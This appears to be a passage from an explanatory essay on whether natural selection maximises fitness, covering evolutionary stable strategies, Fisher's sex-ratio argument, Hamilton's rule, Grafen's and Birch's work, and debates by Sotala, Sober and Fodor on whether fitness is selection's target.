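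Selection can even drive a population to extinction, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. Suppose males with a variant Y chromosome father only sons. Such a male passes his Y chromosome to all his offspring, whereas an ordinary male passes his to only half. If both kinds of male have the same number of offspring, the ratio of variant to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles each generation. Once the variant has replaced the ordinary Y chromosome, no daughters are born and the population dies out.

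The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same result if it takes 2 points to produce one surviving offspring. A population of only cooperators then grows by half each generation, and a population of only defectors shrinks by half. As defectors spread, the population begins to shrink when cooperators fall below 38 per cent. Defectors still leave more offspring than cooperators, so they continue to spread as the population dies out.

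A shrinking population often recovers because the survivors have more food and space, so evolutionary suicide requires harm that doesn't ease as numbers fall. This is true of the harm in the all-male population, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma if individuals still meet partners as often as before.

Changes in the outside world can also lower mean fitness. Suppose pollution reduces the fitness of every type by 0.1 per generation. In the population with fitnesses of 3 and 4, selection raises the mean by 0.071 in the first generation, but the mean still falls from 3.5 to 3.471.

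In this case selection at least reduces the damage, but when the environment fluctuates, selection can increase it. The plants in the earlier example make eight seeds in a wet year and two in a dry year, while their rivals make five in either. If the two types start with equal shares, one wet year raises the share of the first type to 62 per cent. If the next year is dry, mean fitness is 3.15. It would have been 3.5 if selection hadn't changed the shares in the wet year.

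### Whether a rising quantity is a goal

A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that never decreases (or never increases) as a system runs. Mean fitness is a Lyapunov function when fitnesses are constant or the fitness table is symmetric. Someone could therefore argue that evolution has a goal in at least these cases, and perhaps a different goal in other cases.

Lyapunov functions are too easy to find for this argument to work. Chalub, Monsaingeon and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient flow formulations of discrete and continuous evolutionary models*, recall that with only two types, the replicator equation always describes a steepest ascent of some quantity, under Shahshahani's measure of distance. We get this quantity by adding up the difference in fitness between the types as their shares change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference is 1 + x in favour of defectors, where x is the share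 of cooperators, and adding it up gives −(x + x²/2). This rises from −1.5 to 0 as the cooperators disappear. If a rising quantity were enough for a goal, this population would have the goal of eliminating its cooperators, even though that lowers its mean fitness by two thirds. Chalub and colleagues don't claim a global principle of maximisation, and they describe the value of such principles as controversial.

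Jaćimović gives a Lyapunov function for many cases with more than two types. Suppose a population has an evolutionarily stable mixture in which every type is present. This means that the mixture would do better in any slightly different population than that population does on average. The *relative entropy* between the stable shares x̂ᵢ and the current shares xᵢ is

Σ x̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ / xᵢ)

and it falls as the population approaches the stable mixture. If the stable mixture of two types is half and half, the relative entropy is 0.51 when the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, 0.09 when they are 70 and 30, and zero at the end. Jaćimović interprets it as the amount of information that the population still has to learn. But we have to know the final mixture before we can calculate the relative entropy at all, so it can't explain why the population ends up there. Similarly, the difference in temperature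 between a cup of tea and the room always shrinks, and we don't conclude that the tea is trying to match the room.

A system can also have many Lyapunov functions. When types with fitnesses of 3 and 4 compete, mean fitness rises, and so do its square and the share of the fitter type. Nothing in the population makes any one of these the objective, whereas the gardener's program chose its moves by the area alone.

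A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that mean fitness doesn't determine which way a population evolves. Suppose that when a cooperator meets a defector, they split the 5 points and get 2.5 each. If x is the fraction of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is now 2.5 + 0.5x and a defector's is 1 + 1.5x. Cooperators always have higher fitness, so they spread, and mean fitness rises from 1 to 3. The formula for mean fitness is still 1 + 3x − x², because each mixed pair earns 5 points in total under both rules. Bratus and colleagues prove that, in general, mean fitness depends only on the symmetric part of a fitness table. The two populations therefore have the same adaptive landscape, but mean fitness rises in one and falls in the other because the rules divide the points differently, which changes which type leaves more offspring.

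## Do organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness?

A biologist who wants to explain how many eggs a bird lays rarely knows which genes affect the number. She can still count the surviving chicks in nests with different numbers of eggs, work out which number would give a bird the most young, and predict that birds will lay that many. In 1984 Alan Grafen named this approach the *phenotypic gambit*. It is a bet that the details of inheritance won't stop the best available trait from evolving. As Birch explains in *Fitness maximization*, behavioural ecologists make this bet because, for the vast majority of traits in the vast majority of species, nobody has the genetic data needed to do without it.

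The assumption that organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness is about individuals, so it can hold even where mean fitness falls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection lowers mean fitness from 3 to 1 as defectors replace cooperators. But a lone cooperator in the final population would get 0 instead of 1, so each defector is doing as well as it can. Population geneticists have good reasons to doubt that selection maximises averages, but individuals may still behave like maximisers.

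### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists a way to describe such final states. A strategy is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, if no rare alternative can invade a population in which everyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formal definition. Write π(A | B) for the payoff to an individual that plays A against B. Strategy σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, either

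π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ)

or

π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ)

A rare mutant nearly always meets the common strategy, so under the first condition it does worse than σ in nearly all its encounters. Under the second, it does as well as σ there but worse than σ against other mutants. In both cases σ is a best reply to itself, meaning that no individual could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Game theorists call a state in which everyone plays a best reply a *Nash equilibrium*.

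Maynard Smith and Price's example was a contest between two individuals over a resource. Hawks fight until they win or get injured. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. Suppose winning the resource means 2 extra offspring and an injury means 4 fewer. When two Hawks fight, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages a change of (2 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1 offspring.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
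|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A lone Hawk does better than the Doves around it, and a lone Dove does better than the Hawks around it, so neither pure strategy is stable. The ESS is to play Hawk half the time. Against an opponent who does this, Hawk, Dove and any mixture of them all average 0.5. The second condition prevents mutants from spreading. Against a pure Dove, for example, the ESS averages 1.5, while another Dove gets 1.

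If everyone played Dove, everyone would get 1, twice what they get at the ESS. An ESS is the best reply to what the rest of the population is doing, but it can be a poor outcome for the population as a whole.

### The sex ratio

Most male northern elephant seals never mate, yet about as many males are born as females. A population with fewer males could produce more pups, so the surplus of males looks wasteful. R. A. Fisher explained the even ratio in 1930 by counting grandchildren. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* notes that Carl Düsing had made a similar argument in 1884.

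If a generation has 80 females and 20 males, and each female has 2 surviving offspring, there are 160 offspring. Each has one father, so the males average 8 offspring each. A son therefore gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, on average, and any heritable tendency to have sons will spread. If males were more common, selection would favour daughters for the same reason. Neither has an advantage when the sexes are equally common. This holds even if a few males father all the young, because the calculation uses the average number of offspring per male.

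A population with equal numbers of males and females produces fewer offspring than it could with more females. At two offspring per female, a hundred animals would leave 160 offspring if 80 were female, but only 100 if 50 were.

The argument depends on the assumption that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. More generally, according to Basolo, selection equalises parents' total investment in each sex. If a son took twice as much food to raise as a daughter, we would expect two daughters for every son.

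*Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish* (Conover and Van Voorhees, 1990) reports a test of the prediction in a species whose sex depends on both genes and temperature. The researchers kept five populations at constant temperatures for five to six years. At first these temperatures produced a large excess of one sex, but over the following generations the rarer sex became more common until the two were in balance. *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle* (Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues, 1998) reports that fruit fly populations in which an inherited trait produced too many females also evolved toward equal numbers.

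Fisher's reasoning also predicts exceptions. *Fisher vs. the Worms* (Van Goor, Shakes and Haag, 2021) explains that the reasoning applies to large populations that mate at random, and that selection can favour unequal numbers in small, inbred ones. Suppose a mother has 100 offspring that mate only with each other, and one male can fertilise 20 females. Extra sons would only compete with their brothers. With 5 sons and 95 daughters, she would have nearly twice as many grandchildren as with 50 of each.

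### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Counting an animal's own descendants doesn't explain a sterile worker ant, which has none. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed how selection can favour help for relatives, who may carry copies of the same genes. His rule is that selection favours helping when

rb > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. The relatedness, *r*, is the probability that a given gene in the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings, *r* is 1/2.

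Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its full sibling raise three more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours the help. We can check this by counting copies of a rare allele that makes birds help. Half the helper's chicks would inherit the allele, so giving up one chick loses half a copy on average. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the allele and would pass it to half its chicks, so the three extra chicks carry 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of a copy on average. The net gain is a quarter of a copy. If the bird helped a half-sibling (*r* = 1/4), the extra chicks would carry only 3/8 of a copy, for a net loss of an eighth.

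The bird's inclusive fitness rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The 1.5 counts only the three chicks that exist because of the help. Counting all the sibling's chicks would credit the helper with some that would have hatched anyway.

A behavioural ecologist can use inclusive fitness to treat even a sterile worker as a maximiser. But a rule for when one allele spreads does not by itself prove that individuals end up with the best available option.

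### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen (2002) complained that inclusive fitness, ESSs and models of foraging all rest on the same intuition but lack a single underlying theory. In his *Formal Darwinism* project, he tries to supply one by proving links between changes in gene frequency and optimal choice.

Grafen describes changes in gene frequencies with a version of the Price equation. He represents choice with an *optimisation programme*, a tool from economics that consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise. In the simplest case, the quantity is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

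Birch explains two further ideas that connect the halves. There is *scope for selection* if the average value of some possible heritable property would change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible phenotype if it were present.

Suppose birds can lay 4, 5 or 6 eggs and raise 2, 3 or 2.5 chicks on average as a result. Grafen's four links then come to this:

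1. If every bird lays 5 eggs, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If every bird lays 4, there is no scope, because the birds don't differ. There is potential, because a bird that laid 5 would leave more offspring.
3. If some birds lay 4 and others 5, there is scope, and the change in each allele's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every bird lays 5.

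The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that no allele gets more than its fair share of the offspring. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so two birds that swapped phenotypes would swap their expected fitness. That would be false if one bird had a better territory. The 2002 version leaves out social behaviour, and the 2006 version includes it by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise. Both assume that the fitness of a phenotype doesn't depend on how common it is.

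Sickle-cell disease is a problem for the project. At equilibrium the allele frequencies stay constant, although four fifths of people lack the best genotype. This seems to contradict the fourth link. Grafen avoids the contradiction because his definition of scope for selection includes genes that don't exist. A gene that gave protection from malaria without anaemia would spread, so there is still scope. Conversely, a population consisting only of heterozygotes has neither scope nor potential, yet half the children in the next generation will have one of the worse genotypes. The links hold in both cases, but populations don't settle in the state they describe. Birch quotes Grafen's concession that the way the links hold here seems to "contain an element of evasion".

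In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) ask whether the links support the phenotypic gambit. The gambit requires that development doesn't greatly limit which phenotypes can arise, and that genetics doesn't stop the best one from taking over. The links would hold even if genetic obstacles blocked the best phenotype almost everywhere, so they are no evidence against that possibility. Grafen considers heterozygote advantage, one such obstacle, exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that the success of optimality models may well show this, but then that success, rather than the links, justifies the models.

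They think the links are more promising as a way to define fitness. Any quantity that satisfies the third link for every possible heritable property equals Grafen's fitness plus a constant. A theorem can help define fitness even if it gives no reason to expect birds to be well designed.

Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, objects that when fitness depends on how common the types are, mean fitness usually isn't at a maximum, and he considers it implausible that any closely related quantity is. The point about mean fitness doesn't apply to Grafen's links, which concern individuals. The wider point is harder to answer, because the best phenotype changes as the population does. One response is to treat the population's current make-up as part of the environment and require only that phenotypes be best replies to it, as with an ESS. But as Okasha and Paternotte note, the replicator equation doesn't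 always lead a population to an ESS.

Sarkar also asks whether selection on inclusive fitness still counts as selection between individuals. If it doesn't, Grafen's extension to social behaviour departs from the aim of showing that individual selection leads to good design.

### Birch's four varieties

The claim that selection maximises fitness can be about a population's average fitness or about what each organism does. It can also be about where populations settle or about how they change. Birch combines these two distinctions into four principles.

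| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | **MAX-A:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | **MAX-B:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives a population toward greater mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | **MAX-C:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximises its individual fitness | **MAX-D:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives a population toward a point where every organism has that phenotype |

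Under the two principles about change, other factors may prevent the population from reaching the maximum. For social behaviour, inclusive fitness replaces individual fitness. Birch argues that none of the four principles implies any of the others, and that theory has not established any of them as a general principle.

The cases in which mean fitness falls, or settles below its maximum, count against MAX-A and MAX-B, but some of them are compatible with MAX-C. Where fitness depends on what others do, we can read "maximises" as "is the best reply", and a population of defectors then satisfies MAX-C. The sickle-cell equilibrium is harder to reconcile with MAX-C, because most people in that population have a phenotype that is less fit than a feasible alternative.

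Peter Hammerstein's *streetcar theory* (1996) compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could still invade. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium. If "stable equilibrium" refers only to final stops, MAX-C is much more plausible.

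Theory alone can't establish whether a population will reach the final stop, because the right mutation has to occur and the environment has to stay the same while it spreads. If people eliminated malaria before then, the protective mutation would lose its advantage. This defence also relies heavily on mutation, so it doesn't show that selection alone tends to maximise anything.

Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample to MAX-D, because the population keeps cycling without getting closer to an optimum. Grafen's third link holds throughout the cycle, because each type spreads when it is fitter, but the link does not establish whether these short-term gains add up to a lasting improvement.

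Birch doesn't conclude that the four principles are always false. In his later companion paper, he also allows a more generous reading of Grafen, on which MAX-C is true if "equilibrium" means a state with neither scope nor potential for selection. Whether populations tend to reach such states remains an open question.

### Which quantity individuals appear to maximise

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, study what individuals appear to maximise once a population reaches a state that no mutant can invade. Their model has infinitely many small groups, each with the same number of adults. Some offspring stay in their own group and others migrate. A strategy is *uninvadable* if every mutant that appears among its users eventually dies out. They look for a *goal function*, a formula that scores outcomes for an individual. The uninvadable strategies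 should be exactly those that individuals would choose if each maximised its own score, given what the others do.

If the population mixes completely, individuals behave as if they were maximising their own fitness, however complicated their interactions are. If offspring often stay close to home, neighbours are often relatives, and the obvious candidate for what individuals maximise is the textbook measure, which adds the neighbours' fitness, weighted by relatedness, to the individual's own.

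This candidate works for very small changes in behaviour, where it gives the same condition as Hamilton's rule, but it can fail for larger ones. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two adults per group and little migration, in which individuals maximising this quantity would abandon the uninvadable strategy. With different payoffs, they would stick to a strategy that mutants can invade. A mutant's success depends on its whole line of descendants over many generations, including how often they live next to one another. Selection itself affects how often that happens, so a fixed relatedness can't fully represent it. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple goal function works in general.

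They do find one for *weak selection*, where behaviour has only a small effect on survival or fertility. It combines three things, which are easiest to see with two adults per group:

- the individual's own payoff
- the payoff each would get if the neighbour behaved the same way
- the individual's payoff minus the neighbour's

The second matters because relatives tend to inherit the same behaviour, and the third because neighbours' offspring compete for the same places. The weights depend on migration. If one adult per group dies at a time and half the offspring migrate, relatedness is 1/3 and the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

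Now suppose an individual can share food, at a cost of 1 to itself and a gain of 3 to its neighbour. If the neighbour doesn't share, sharing gives payoffs of −1 and 3, and if both shared, each would get 2. The score for sharing is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 3) = −0.4

The score for not sharing is 0, so the individual keeps its food. If we apply Hamilton's rule directly to these payoffs, *rb* is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which equals *c*. Local competition makes sharing the worse choice, because some of the neighbour's extra offspring take places that the sharer's own offspring could have had. Sharing would be worthwhile only if the neighbour gained more than 5. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if *b* and *c* measure the effects on fitness after this competition.

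Later work has extended the result but kept its main restriction. *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2019) covers populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. In an uninvadable state, an exact version of inclusive fitness is at its maximum, in the sense of a best reply. But this quantity belongs to all the carriers of an allele within a class, and it depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. Each individual appears to maximise an inclusive fitness of its own only under weak selection, and then only approximately.

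Even when a goal function predicts behaviour, it isn't unique. Lehmann and colleagues point out that any transformation that keeps its scores in the same order predicts the same behaviour. We can therefore use the function to predict what an animal will do without supposing that the animal contains the formula.

### When an organism counts as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that we can reasonably treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits work together toward a single overall goal. A wolf's legs, eyes and stomach all help it to survive and raise cubs, so it makes sense to ask what a wolf should do to raise more cubs.

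Some fruit flies fail this condition because different parts of their genome benefit from different sex ratios among their offspring. A male passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, so a mutation on the X can spread by making him father mostly daughters. Genes on chromosomes other than the X and Y pass to both sexes, and they leave more copies through sons when females are in excess. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* explains that selection then favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress the bias towards daughters.

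Conflicts like this are limited in most organisms because most genes follow Mendel's rules. A gene that can't bias its own inheritance usually spreads by helping its bearer, or its bearer's relatives, to reproduce, and so do the genes around it. It can therefore be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent when explaining its running speed, but not when explaining the sex of its young.

### The practical case for optimality models

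Behavioural ecologists could defend their models by their results instead of relying on a universal theorem. In the case of the sex ratio, the same reasoning predicts equal numbers of males and females in large, mixed populations and an excess of daughters where siblings mate, and experimental populations have evolved in the predicted direction. Birch accepts that selection has produced some traits that come close to maximising fitness among the feasible options. But successful examples don't establish how often the models fail, and the sex ratio is an unusually favourable case because the argument needs few details about the animal.

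How much the missing theorem matters depends on what biologists want from the models. Birch doesn't object to using them to generate hypotheses, and he says the phenotypic gambit consistently produces plausible ones. Biologists who use the gambit can ignore genetic details they can't discover, but they have to measure costs, benefits and relatedness. But if a model predicts five eggs and the birds lay five, the explanation might be right only by luck. Birch wouldn't count it as knowledge until someone had checked that the genetics of egg number fits the explanation.

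He also suggests working backwards from traits to the conditions under which they evolved. Selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so a trait close to its optimum is a sign that such conditions once held. If birds lay the best number of eggs, biologists can ask what mating pattern, supply of mutations and climate stability would have let selection produce that number, and then look for independent evidence of each.

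## Is fitness the target of selection or a measure of its strength?

Even where selection makes organisms fitter, it may not select for fitness itself. In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala argued that selection favours different traits in different circumstances, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours each one. One of his examples is England's peppered moths, most of which were once pale, which hid them from birds. When factory soot blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see and grew more common. When the air grew cleaner, pale moths took over again. Sotala thinks that saying selection favoured higher fitness throughout obscures the fact that the favoured colour changed.

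### Breeding light moths

Sotala also imagines a breeder who keeps 100 moths and prefers light ones. One gene, with a light allele and a dark allele, largely determines their colour. She breeds all the moths with two light alleles, three quarters of those with one of each (which look light enough to her), and half of those with two dark alleles.

| Alleles | Moths | Share she breeds | Moths that breed | Their light alleles | Their dark alleles |
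|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 72 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 108 | 52 |

The light allele starts with 120 of the 200 copies, a share of 0.6. Among the moths that breed, it has 108 of 160, or 0.675. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm cells to the next generation, the 120 original light alleles leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark ones leave 2,600. Each light allele therefore leaves 45 copies on average, which is its fitness, and each dark allele leaves 32.5.

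Average fitness also rises. If the chosen moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same percentages again, about 84 per cent of their offspring will get to breed, up from 80 per cent. But Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder is optimising the moths for fitness. She wants light moths, and the fitness figures measure how much she favours them. If she preferred dark moths and reversed her percentages, the light allele's frequency would fall from 0.6 to 0.51, and average fitness would still rise. Whatever she selects for, the alleles that produce it will have the higher fitness.

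Strictly, the strength of selection depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses, here about 1.4. With that qualification, Sotala's view has a precedent. Kimbrough (1980) examined four definitions of fitness in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* and argued that each makes fitness a measure of the intensity of selection. He thought this explained why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

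Fitness combines the effects of the breeder's preference and everything else that influences copying, including influences that work against her. Suppose moths with at least one dark allele leave twice as many offspring as the others. If she keeps the same percentages, the light allele now falls from 0.6 to 0.58, so the dark allele is fitter even though she still favours light moths. Once she notices the fall, she can breed only the moths with two light alleles.

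### Taking away the breeder

Sotala argues that the equations stay the same whether a breeder or birds remove the moths. He's right about the equations, but they can't show whether anything in the wild corresponds to the breeder's wish for light moths. The Price equation also gave the same numbers whether a reader gave away her shortest novels or damp ruined them.

One reply to Sotala is that the causes run in a different order in the two cases. The breeder starts with a preference for light moths and arranges their surroundings so that light moths have the higher fitness. In a wood, the colour of the trees comes first, and it affects which moths the birds find and so which colour spreads. If soot blackened the walls of her shed, the breeder would go on breeding light moths, whereas soot in a wood makes dark moths spread. Both before and after the soot, the colour that spreads in the wood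 is the one that helps moths to survive.

This is a good reason not to treat a colour as the wild equivalent of the breeder's aim, but it doesn't show that fitness is the equivalent instead. The breeder changes her methods when they stop producing light moths, whereas nothing in a wood does the same when the moths' average fitness falls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection itself lowered average fitness by two thirds. Without a breeder, we can still ask which of the moths' properties caused some of them to leave more offspring than others, because this question about causes doesn't require anyone to have an aim.

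### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to draw a distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes a passage describing the toy as a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes in them, large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls inside by size, with the smallest at the bottom. The balls also differ in colour. Suppose that all the smallest balls are green, and that no others are.

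Shaking the toy then selects green balls, because they are the ones that reach the bottom. But it selects them *for* being small, since a small red ball would fall just as far and a large green one would get stuck.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, applies the same distinction to organisms. There is *selection of* a trait if individuals with it have a higher average fitness than those without it, and *selection for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The two can differ. If a harmless or slightly harmful gene lies close to a useful one on a chromosome, both may spread together, which geneticists call hitchhiking. There is then selection of both genes, but selection for only the useful one.

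More than one property can meet the second definition. In a sooty wood, a moth survives because it is dark and therefore hard to see. Both properties cause its survival, so there is selection for both. Sotala allows for this when he says selection may have optimised the moths for dark colour or, more abstractly, for a colour that suits their surroundings.

Sober's distinction suggests that there is no selection for fitness itself, which supports Sotala. In the toy, a ball's fitness corresponds to its chance of reaching the bottom. The balls that reach the bottom are mostly those that had a good chance of doing so, but their size explains why they had it. Similarly, dark moths spread because of their colour, the soot and the birds. Adding that they were likely to leave more offspring summarises the effect of these causes and doesn't identify another one.

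The toy is misleading in other ways, and *From Toys to Games* argues that we should stop thinking of natural selection as a filter. The balls don't multiply, and the holes stay the same size however many balls pass through. In a population, a trait can become more or less useful as it spreads, as with the toxin-producing bacteria.

### Whether "survival of the fittest" is a tautology

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and Darwin later adopted it as another name for natural selection. Critics have objected that if the fittest organisms are just the ones that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive, which is true by definition and so can't explain a change such as moths becoming darker.

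Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a disposition, or *propensity*, to leave offspring. Even if lightning kills one of two identical twins before it has children, the twins were equally fit. Since a fit organism can die young or leave fewer offspring than an unfit one, "the fittest survive" is no longer true by definition.

The reply doesn't remove the whole difficulty. The improved principle is that types with a higher expected number of offspring will probably leave more offspring, and in a large population this is close to a truth of probability theory. Kimbrough's answer is to accept that one part of the theory is empty and to look for its content elsewhere. He divides the theory into three claims:

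1. If selection occurs and nothing counterbalances it, a population will evolve.
2. Selection that nothing fully counterbalances has often occurred, and still does.
3. Selection of this kind has produced much of evolution, including most species.

The first follows from the definitions of selection and evolution. The other two are about what has happened in the world and could have been false. For instance, mutation might have scrambled every useful trait before the trait could spread. Kimbrough notes that the third is still open to question because biologists disagree about how new species form.

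If Mills and Beatty are right, an organism has its fitness before biologists count its offspring. Even before any bird arrives, a dark moth in a sooty wood has a better chance of leaving offspring than a pale one. This is compatible with Sotala's view, because a measure can describe something real, as a thermometer reading does.

Another way to avoid the tautology is to define fitness without mentioning offspring. On a definition based on Dennett's work, one organism is fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is either too vague to use or, taken literally, still depends on reproduction, because every design problem would then be relative to the overall objective of leaving offspring. A thick coat, for example, would solve a problem only if staying warm helped its owner to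 reproduce.

### Whether fitness is a single quantity

Even specialists use "fitness" to mean more than one thing. *Fitness as a function* (1986) separates three meanings: the relative rate at which a genotype increases, the totality of an organism's adaptive properties, and the propensity to leave offspring. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin argued in 2004 that the second meaning, Darwin's idea of organisms fitted to their surroundings, is a different concept from the reproductive rates in the equations of population genetics, and that the two belong to different explanations. They also denied that any single measure of reproduction can predict, for every kind of life history, which type will spread.

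The timing of reproduction shows why. Godfrey-Smith's quick variant outgrew the slow one even though both left the same number of offspring, but in a shrinking population the slow variant has the advantage. Suppose individuals of an early type reproduce at age one and then die, those of a late type do so at age two, and both types leave an average of 0.5 surviving offspring. After two years, a founder of the early type has an average of 0.25 descendants and a founder of the late type has 0.5, so the late type makes up a growing share of the population.

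Counting offspring can also miss an advantage that appears a generation later. In Fisher's sex-ratio argument, parents who produce more of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, but not more offspring.

A biologist could avoid these problems by defining a type's fitness as the rate at which it actually grows. That definition works for every life history, but it gives no way to predict the rate from facts about the organisms. On Sotala's view, too, biologists have to say which quantity they mean, because a measure of the strength of selection has to suit the organism's life history.

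### Fodor's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor challenged the idea of "selection for" in *Against Darwinism*, and expanded the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so when animals with hearts leave more offspring, both traits spread equally. According to this argument, selection cannot separate two traits that always occur together, even though biologists want to say that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping.

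Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this for hearts:

1. If there is selection for pumping but not for thumping, then pumping would spread without thumping if the two came apart, and thumping would not spread without pumping.
2. For this to be true, either selection must be an agent that chooses pumping, or there must be laws about which traits selection favours.
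3. Selection has no mind and can't choose anything.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends too heavily on circumstances. Large size helps some animals and small size helps others.
5. Therefore, there is no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping.

The argument makes the breeder in Sotala's example seem essential. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini note that people who bred animals for more milk or better wool also got floppy ears and curly tails. We know these traits were side effects because we can ask the breeders what they wanted, but in the wild there is no breeder to ask.

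Sober replies that we don't need to ask anybody, because "selection for" is about causes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves explain that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Biologists could likewise muffle the sound of a heart that still pumps, or stop a heart from pumping while it still makes its noise, and see which change harms survival. If two genes always occur together in nature, geneticists can disable each one separately in the laboratory. The scientists who do these experiments have minds, but the causal facts they discover were already there.

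Sober also rejects the claim that there can't be laws of selection. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass and position of the Sun, the Moon and everything else, but it still obeys a law with variables for all of these. He offers Fisher's sex-ratio argument as a law of selection. It refers to no particular species or place, and we can use it to work out what would happen if a population had too many males. Philosophers who insist that laws must rest on observation may refuse to call it a law, because its conclusion follows mathematically from its assumptions. Sober thinks this dispute is mostly about terminology.

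In replies to their critics, added to the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say it would be preposterous to deny that there are facts about which traits cause fitness, or that scientists can discover them. They object that the *theory* of natural selection can't distinguish these traits from the ones that merely accompany them. This is much less damaging than the conclusion of the five steps. A general theory rarely settles particular cases without further information. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to work out how heavy Jupiter is only after observing its moons. Similarly, biologists can use the theory of selection once they know from experiments or field studies what a trait does.

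### The case for a common criterion

The most questionable part of Sotala's argument is his description of the traits that selection favours as "in an important sense chosen at random". Each moth colour spread when it helped moths to survive and reproduce. Long legs in wolves and trunks in plants spread for the same reason. If moths had become darker and lighter for reasons unconnected with survival, we could only list the colours in order. According to the reply about the order of causes, survival and reproduction are therefore a better candidate for what evolution optimises than any function that alternates between light and dark.

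This reply also compares evolution with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic may win games early in training and stop working once opponents have learned to counter it, but training rewards winning throughout. Sotala answers that in some bacteria, selection first favours producing a toxin and later favours not producing it, which he compares to rewarding a player for winning and then for losing. But making a toxin is more like a tactic than a victory, because in both periods the bacteria that spread are the ones that leave more copies.

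The comparison with Go is weaker evidence that selection has a target. AlphaGo's training checks who won and uses the result to adjust the program. Bacteria multiply without any such check, so the constant criterion describes which bacteria spread but does not cause them to spread.

The criterion also needs careful wording, because alleles with biased inheritance can spread without making any individual fitter. Successful alleles all leave more copies of *themselves*, usually but not always by helping their bearers reproduce.

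It is partly true by definition that the traits selection has favoured all aided reproduction, since on Sober's definition there is selection for a trait only if it does so. But the definition doesn't settle whether complicated organs such as eyes and wings arose mainly through selection for what they do, rather than through drift or hitchhiking. If they did, a zoologist who finds an unfamiliar organ that uses a lot of energy can expect that it helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, even before she knows how. She couldn't infer this from a list of the traits that selection has favoured in other species.

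Sober's comparison with physics shows how both sides can be partly right. Gravity and electrical attraction obey different laws, but a force of a given size accelerates a body equally whichever source it comes from. Selection also has many sources, including birds, shade and a shortage of males, which are described by what Sober calls *source laws*. A single set of *consequence laws* describes how selection changes a population, whatever its source. Fitness links the two sets of laws, as force does in physics. It measures the strength of selection, as Sotala says, and very different cases share it, as his critics say. But sharing a measure doesn't give selection an aim, just as a stone doesn't fall in order to obtain force.

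### Which disagreements matter

Suppose two biologists watch dark moths spread through a sooty wood. They agree about the soot, the birds and the number of moths of each colour, but one says selection is targeting dark colour and the other says it is targeting reproductive success. They disagree only about words, since both would predict the same number of dark moths next year.

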